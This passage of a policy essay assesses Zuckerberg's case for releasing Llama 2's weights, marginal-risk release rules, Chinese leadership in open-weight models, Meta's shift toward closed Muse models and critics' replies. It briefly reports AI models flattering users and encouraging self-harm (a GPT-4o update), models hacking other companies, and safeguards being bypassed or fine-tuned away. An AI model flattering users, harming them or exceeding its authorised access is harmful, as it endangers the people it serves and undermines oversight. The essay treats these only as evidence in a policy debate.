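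None of this directly measures Llama 2. RAND did not name its chatbots, and the studies from 2026 relied mainly on closed models that were two years newer. But Llama 2 was clearly behind the best models even in 2023. Touvron and colleagues reported that its largest version scored 68.9 percent on a broad test of knowledge, against 86.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4. If much stronger models in 2025 gave novices bad advice and did not clearly help them finish practical work, Llama 2 probably added very little to what a determined person could already do. Zuckerberg's reply was therefore probably right about Llama 2. It would be a mistake to extend it to later models, since the answer depends on how capable the model is.

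Marginal risk is also a difficult rule to use for deciding on releases because each model a company releases becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Kimi K3.1 Pro looked restrained beside DeepSeek's model, although it solved more than twice as many of the hacking tasks as Kimi K3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of small increases, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one. A company that compares its model only with the latest open rival would miss this cumulative increase.

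### How far the comparison with open source software holds

Zuckerberg also argued that open source software is safer because more people can examine it and share fixes. Part of this argument applies to language models. Researchers outside the large companies can study an open-weight model in ways that a closed one does not allow. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this makes them more likely to find harmful flaws but doesn't guarantee that they will. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's R1, whose release in January 2025 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the best available.

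*Deep Ignorance* is an even better example for Meta's case. O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3, one of Meta's later open-weight models, to build the keyword list for their filter, and they published their models, data and code. Their method is a shared fix of the kind Zuckerberg described, and developers can also apply it to closed models.

Outsiders could inspect less of Llama 2 than of ordinary open source software. Meta released the weights and the code for running the model, but not the training data or the training code. Someone who wanted to know whether Llama 2 had been trained on dangerous material could test the model with prompts, but couldn't look through the training data.

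The bigger problem is that a developer cannot recall copies of an open model after somebody finds a fault. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version, which removed the faulty one for everybody. As Casper and colleagues point out, it could not have done the same with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. A site such as Hugging Face can stop offering a model, which will deter casual users, but people can still use the copies they already have.

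Other software has the same problem, since nobody can force the owner of an old copy to install an update, but the incentives are different. A flaw in a web server mostly endangers the people who run it, so they have good reason to install the repair. When a language model gives dangerous help, the danger may come from the person running it, who then has good reason to keep the old version.

Sharing also spreads changes that make models less safe. An open community can improve a model's safety but can't make everyone adopt the improvement. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. The best-documented harm comes from image models, where modified open-weight versions have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

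Defenders of open release have a good answer to much of this: critics compare open models with an ideal closed model that does not exist. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that skilled attackers could get past models' safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty obtaining sensitive information, even though the leading models they used were closed. Thieves might also steal a closed model's weights, exposing the public to the risks of an open release without the benefits.

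*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) takes this defence further. It concedes that users can remove a model's safeguards with little computing power, but treats those safeguards as one of several protections, along with testing before release, gradual release and ways of tracing a model's output. On this view, the ease of removing Llama 2's safeguards is a reason to build other protections, and keeping the weights private would be a poor substitute for them.

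Experience so far gives the defenders some support. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which favours stricter safety requirements for powerful open models, acknowledges that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warns against treating this as evidence of safety. The warning is fair for much more capable models that have been available for only a few months, but it seems too strict for Llama 2, which people had been able to misuse for more than two years by then.

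The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration similarly concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It also recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor open models and to act as they became more capable. Zuckerberg's promise to reconsider once AI reached superintelligence would not have required such monitoring before then.

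## What happened to US leadership and to Meta's openness

Zuckerberg warned the senators that the next leading open model came from Abu Dhabi. He almost certainly meant Falcon 180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre there, had released a week before the forum. Falcon had 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, compared with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens for the largest Llama 2. On Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models, Falcon scored 68.74 and Llama 2 scored 67.35.

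The claim was accurate, and if Zuckerberg meant that Falcon came second, he slightly overrated Llama 2. But Falcon's lead was small for a model that cost far more to run. When Hugging Face added new tests to its leaderboard that November, the two models scored almost the same. Falcon never became the world's standard, and the serious competition came from China.

### Who led in open-weight models

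In 2023 the best open models were well behind the closed ones. The research firm SemiAnalysis averaged results from four benchmarks, scaled so that the best result of each period counts as 100. The largest Llama 2 model scored 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, narrowed the gap in December 2023, and Llama 3.1 405B put Meta in front in July 2024. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which came within two points of OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same measure. No American company appears to have retaken the lead in open-weight models since.

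In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open models lagged behind closed ones. For each open model, he counted the days between the public release of its weights and the earlier release of the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score on one index.

| Open-weight model | Country | Weights public | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
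| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | United States | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | China | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | China | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | United States | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag grows every day until a better open model appears. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

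These figures depend heavily on the choice of tests. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and reports a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Raschka's estimates of the lag may therefore be somewhat too low. He also points out that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release.

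One can read this record as refuting Zuckerberg. He wanted the United States to keep leading and to define the standard, and he offered open release as a way to do it. Meta released its models for two years, and Chinese companies overtook it anyway. The United States kept its overall lead in AI, but mostly through companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that kept their best weights private. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the four highest-scoring models on 1 September 2026 are closed and the next four are open.

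Later reporting also supports his warning that the world would build on someone else's models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described open-weight models as a category "currently dominated by China". Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reported that Chinese models were becoming popular with American companies that wanted to cut their AI bills, and in developing countries such as Kenya and Uganda. Zuckerberg had wanted American companies and their government to shape the models that everyone used, but Washington has much less influence over the Chinese developer Moonshot than over Meta.

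However, the timing doesn't fit a simple version of the warning. DeepSeek matched GPT-4o while Meta was still releasing its best models, and Meta turned to a closed model only after falling behind. American reluctance to release weights therefore can't explain how China took the lead, though it may help explain why China stayed ahead.

Moonshot also had its own reasons to be open. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that demand for Kimi K3 exceeded the company's computing capacity so quickly that it stopped accepting new subscriptions after three days. Releasing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines. A developer short of chips has this incentive whatever American companies do.

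Zuckerberg was therefore right that foreign companies would fill any gap, but he overestimated how much openness would help keep America ahead. Openness let Meta compete to set the standard, but Meta also needed the best open model, and it lost that lead in late 2024.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks national leadership depends on other things. In *Our position on open-weights models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, he argued that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. He added that the most dangerous Chinese model might be one trained in secret for the army and the security services. Zuckerberg also supports export controls on chips, but the two disagree about distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Amodei wants to stop companies from doing this on an industrial scale because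 it brings China to within a few months of the American frontier, whereas Zuckerberg considers it essential to open source AI.

### Who gained from access

Zuckerberg had also said that open release democratises access. In March 2025, Meta announced that its Llama models had reached a billion downloads. The figure is hard to interpret because automated systems download the same model repeatedly and some people never use the models they download. Still, it is large enough to show that many developers wanted the models.

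Late in 2025, researchers at MIT and Hugging Face estimated that Chinese developers accounted for about 17 percent of the past year's downloads of new open models, and American developers for about 16 percent. The newsletter Interconnects describes adoption as "brutally concentrated", because many companies release open models but users settle on a few.

Businesses gained lower prices and another supplier. Mozilla found that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on a general index and cost 60 percent as much. The saving depends on which models are compared, though. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 but the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

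Some users gained things that a closed service could hardly have offered. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. It also mentions a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's case is an argument for owning a model, and Meta can't take credit for it.

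Access to the strongest models is more limited in practice. Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), and very few people own the hardware to run it. Most users will rent access to it from a company that does, and that company can filter their requests. This fits Zuckerberg's 2023 remark that cloud providers' filters would cover the systems most people use. But a criminal group or a foreign government could afford the hardware.

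*Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) says that Llama gave Meta influence in the wider AI ecosystem, while rivals earned more by selling access to closed models. This was a reasonable trade for Meta because it made most of its money from advertising.

### Meta's policy from 2024 to 2026

Zuckerberg made his fullest case for openness in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter he published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He predicted that Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry starting the next year, which did not happen. He separated two safety risks: unintentional harm, which outsiders could help find and fix, and deliberate misuse. On misuse, according to Time's summary, he argued that governments and large companies would have more computing power than bad actors and could use their own AI to police them, as long as everyone had models of a similar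 generation.

In his 2023 argument to the Senate, Zuckerberg relied on safeguards that Meta could build into a model or the services around it. By 2024 he also relied on defenders being stronger than attackers, an argument that still applies if someone removes the safeguards.

In February 2025 Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework*, which finally gave conditions for withholding a model, as Hawley and Blumenthal had requested in 2023. The framework covers catastrophic attacks using cyber, chemical or biological weapons and sorts models by how much they would help:

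- If a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the listed attacks, and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would stop developing it.
- If a model would help significantly without being enough to make an attack possible, Meta would restrict it to a small group of staff and not release it until it had reduced the risk.
- If a model would not help significantly, Meta could release it.

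This is a much better rule than waiting for superintelligence. Its weak point is the word "uniquely", which makes the standard depend on what competitors have already released. Like other tests of marginal risk, it could therefore loosen over time. Meta also makes the assessment itself.

In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote in a short note, *Personal Superintelligence*, that superintelligence was in sight. He said it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). This is the closest thing to the reconsideration he had promised the Senate.

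Meta may have had commercial as well as safety reasons for its new caution. Fortune (2025) pointed out that open release lets rivals copy a company's technology, and cited Zuckerberg's 2024 statement that Meta's business did not depend on selling access to models. A year after the note, Meta was selling access. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the caution came from safety concerns and how much from commercial interests.

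The new policy took effect with the Muse models, which Meta developed in a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta announced the first of them in *Introducing Muse Spark* on 8 April 2026. Meta kept Muse Spark closed, and did the same with Muse Spark 1.1 in July, when it began charging developers for access.

On 10 August Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, which can run on a laptop. Nolan reports that Meta made Glimmer by distilling the larger Muse Spark, and it has 30 billion parameters, according to the news site AiSeek (2026). The New York Times can therefore hardly be right to call the two models nearly identical.

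A much larger release followed on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) described a model with 816 billion parameters that could run on high-end Apple desktop computers. It was apparently the version of Muse Spark 1.2 that Zuckerberg had promised in August. Less than seven weeks later, Amazon's Ergo replaced it as the best American open model.

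Meta had released another model, Muse Wonder, earlier the same week. AiSeek reports that Meta acknowledged Muse Spark Open was less capable than Wonder. If so, and if Spark Open was the most capable American open-weight model, Wonder's weights cannot have been public. Meta now seems to keep its best model closed and release the weights of weaker ones, much as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. This is consistent with Zuckerberg's 2023 statement that Meta was not zealous about open source, but it differs greatly from the practice he was defending.

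### The essays of July and August 2026

In 2023 Zuckerberg said superintelligence was the development that might lead Meta to stop releasing model weights. By summer 2026 he was presenting it as the main reason to spread AI as widely as possible.

In a Wall Street Journal article on 28 July, *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg (2026) argued that if only a few institutions had access to superintelligence, they would end up controlling economics, science and politics, even if they meant well. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI CEOs*, reported that he made an exception for biological risks, where "more coordination between governments and other institutions" might be appropriate. For most other dangers, including cyberattacks, he preferred wide access to open source tools.

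Meta followed on 10 August with a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. In it, Zuckerberg argues that no single superintelligence could be good to everybody because people want different and conflicting things. He concludes that safety must come from a balance of power, with many people directing AI systems that check one another. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he reasons, they could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everybody had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. Similarly, one person with superhuman hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had those skills, the owners of computer systems would find and repair the weaknesses first.

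In the essay, Zuckerberg wants to distribute the *use* of superintelligence, mainly through Meta's own services. Billions of people would get free versions, and paying customers would bid for extra computing power in an auction. His only promise about model weights is that Meta will resume releasing "some open source models", so Meta could provide all the access he describes without letting anyone download its best model.

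He also keeps several limits:

- Companies should continue to reduce biological and chemical risks in their models, and should change their strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. Governments should control the physical materials.
- Meta's board will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them.
- Companies should give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it can repair critical systems early.
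- If American companies get more than a few months ahead, taking longer to reduce risks may be safer.

The board's role is the most useful of these, since Zuckerberg admits that nobody should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. But he controls a majority of the votes at Meta, which gives him great influence over who sits on the board. He also doesn't give any level of capability at which Meta would keep a model's weights private. The *Frontier AI Framework* was more specific about this 18 months earlier.

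Zuckerberg objects most firmly to policies that would delay American releases. He writes that slowing them "even by a month" could add significant risk, because foreign models might catch up. Yet in a September post on X, Zuckerberg (2026) said that Meta had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security, and that he was proud of the result. The two statements are consistent only if a company can be trusted to choose its own delays. He thinks it can, because customers will reject AI agents that don't do what they ask and companies are liable for harm.

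The first of these incentives is weakest for open-weight models, because someone who downloads a model to commit a crime also wants it to do what they ask.

### Replies to the essays

Anthony Aguirre, head of the AI safety nonprofit Future of Life Institute, objected that Meta could not control what it proposed to build. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* reports that he cited at least three recent cases of AI models, including one of Meta's, hacking other companies. He asked what made Meta think anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable", and called on governments to arrange a pause.

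Zuckerberg's essay only partly answers Aguirre's objection. Zuckerberg expects many AI systems to check each other, but this assumes that people are directing most of them, which Aguirre doubts. However, the objection applies equally to closed models. Aguirre opposes building superintelligence at all, so his argument does not settle whether a government should allow the release of weights in the meantime.

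Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, accepted more of the case for open source AI. He thought shared access would help protect voting systems and public benefits from hackers. But he said that if everyone used AI systems designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if the systems were fully open. He wanted as much competition as possible. This is also a fair criticism of the 2023 remarks, since Zuckerberg had asked senators to favor an American standard when Meta's was the leading American candidate.

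The journalist Casey Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, objected in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* that Zuckerberg never explains how to handle a harm that people cannot learn from and correct afterwards, such as an engineered pandemic. This is a serious gap. Zuckerberg proposes to adjust once harmful examples emerge. A company with a closed model could at least do that, but Meta could not adjust copies of an open model that people had already downloaded.

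Amodei offered the most developed alternative. He proposed mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He rejected a ban on open-weight models, and noted that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese ones would do little to prevent misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

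Amodei and Zuckerberg disagree mainly about whether defenders have the advantage. In biology, Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a vaccine would take years to develop and distribute. Zuckerberg expects physical materials to be easier to control than knowledge. If Amodei is right about the materials, that safeguard fails, and giving everyone the same model would help attackers more than defenders. Neither man has shown that he is right. An advantage of Amodei's proposal is that nobody has to settle the question first, since a model that passed the tests could still be released.

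Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain from rules that held back open competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) cites David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, among the critics who fear that such scrutiny could entrench the largest companies. Amodei's proposal would also apply to Anthropic, but a large company can afford testing more easily than a small one.

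The leading open-weight developers are Chinese, which poses a harder problem. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to work, but thinks China might agree to limited cooperation because it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons. Without an agreement, an American law could delay Meta's and Amazon's open models while Moonshot kept releasing stronger ones.
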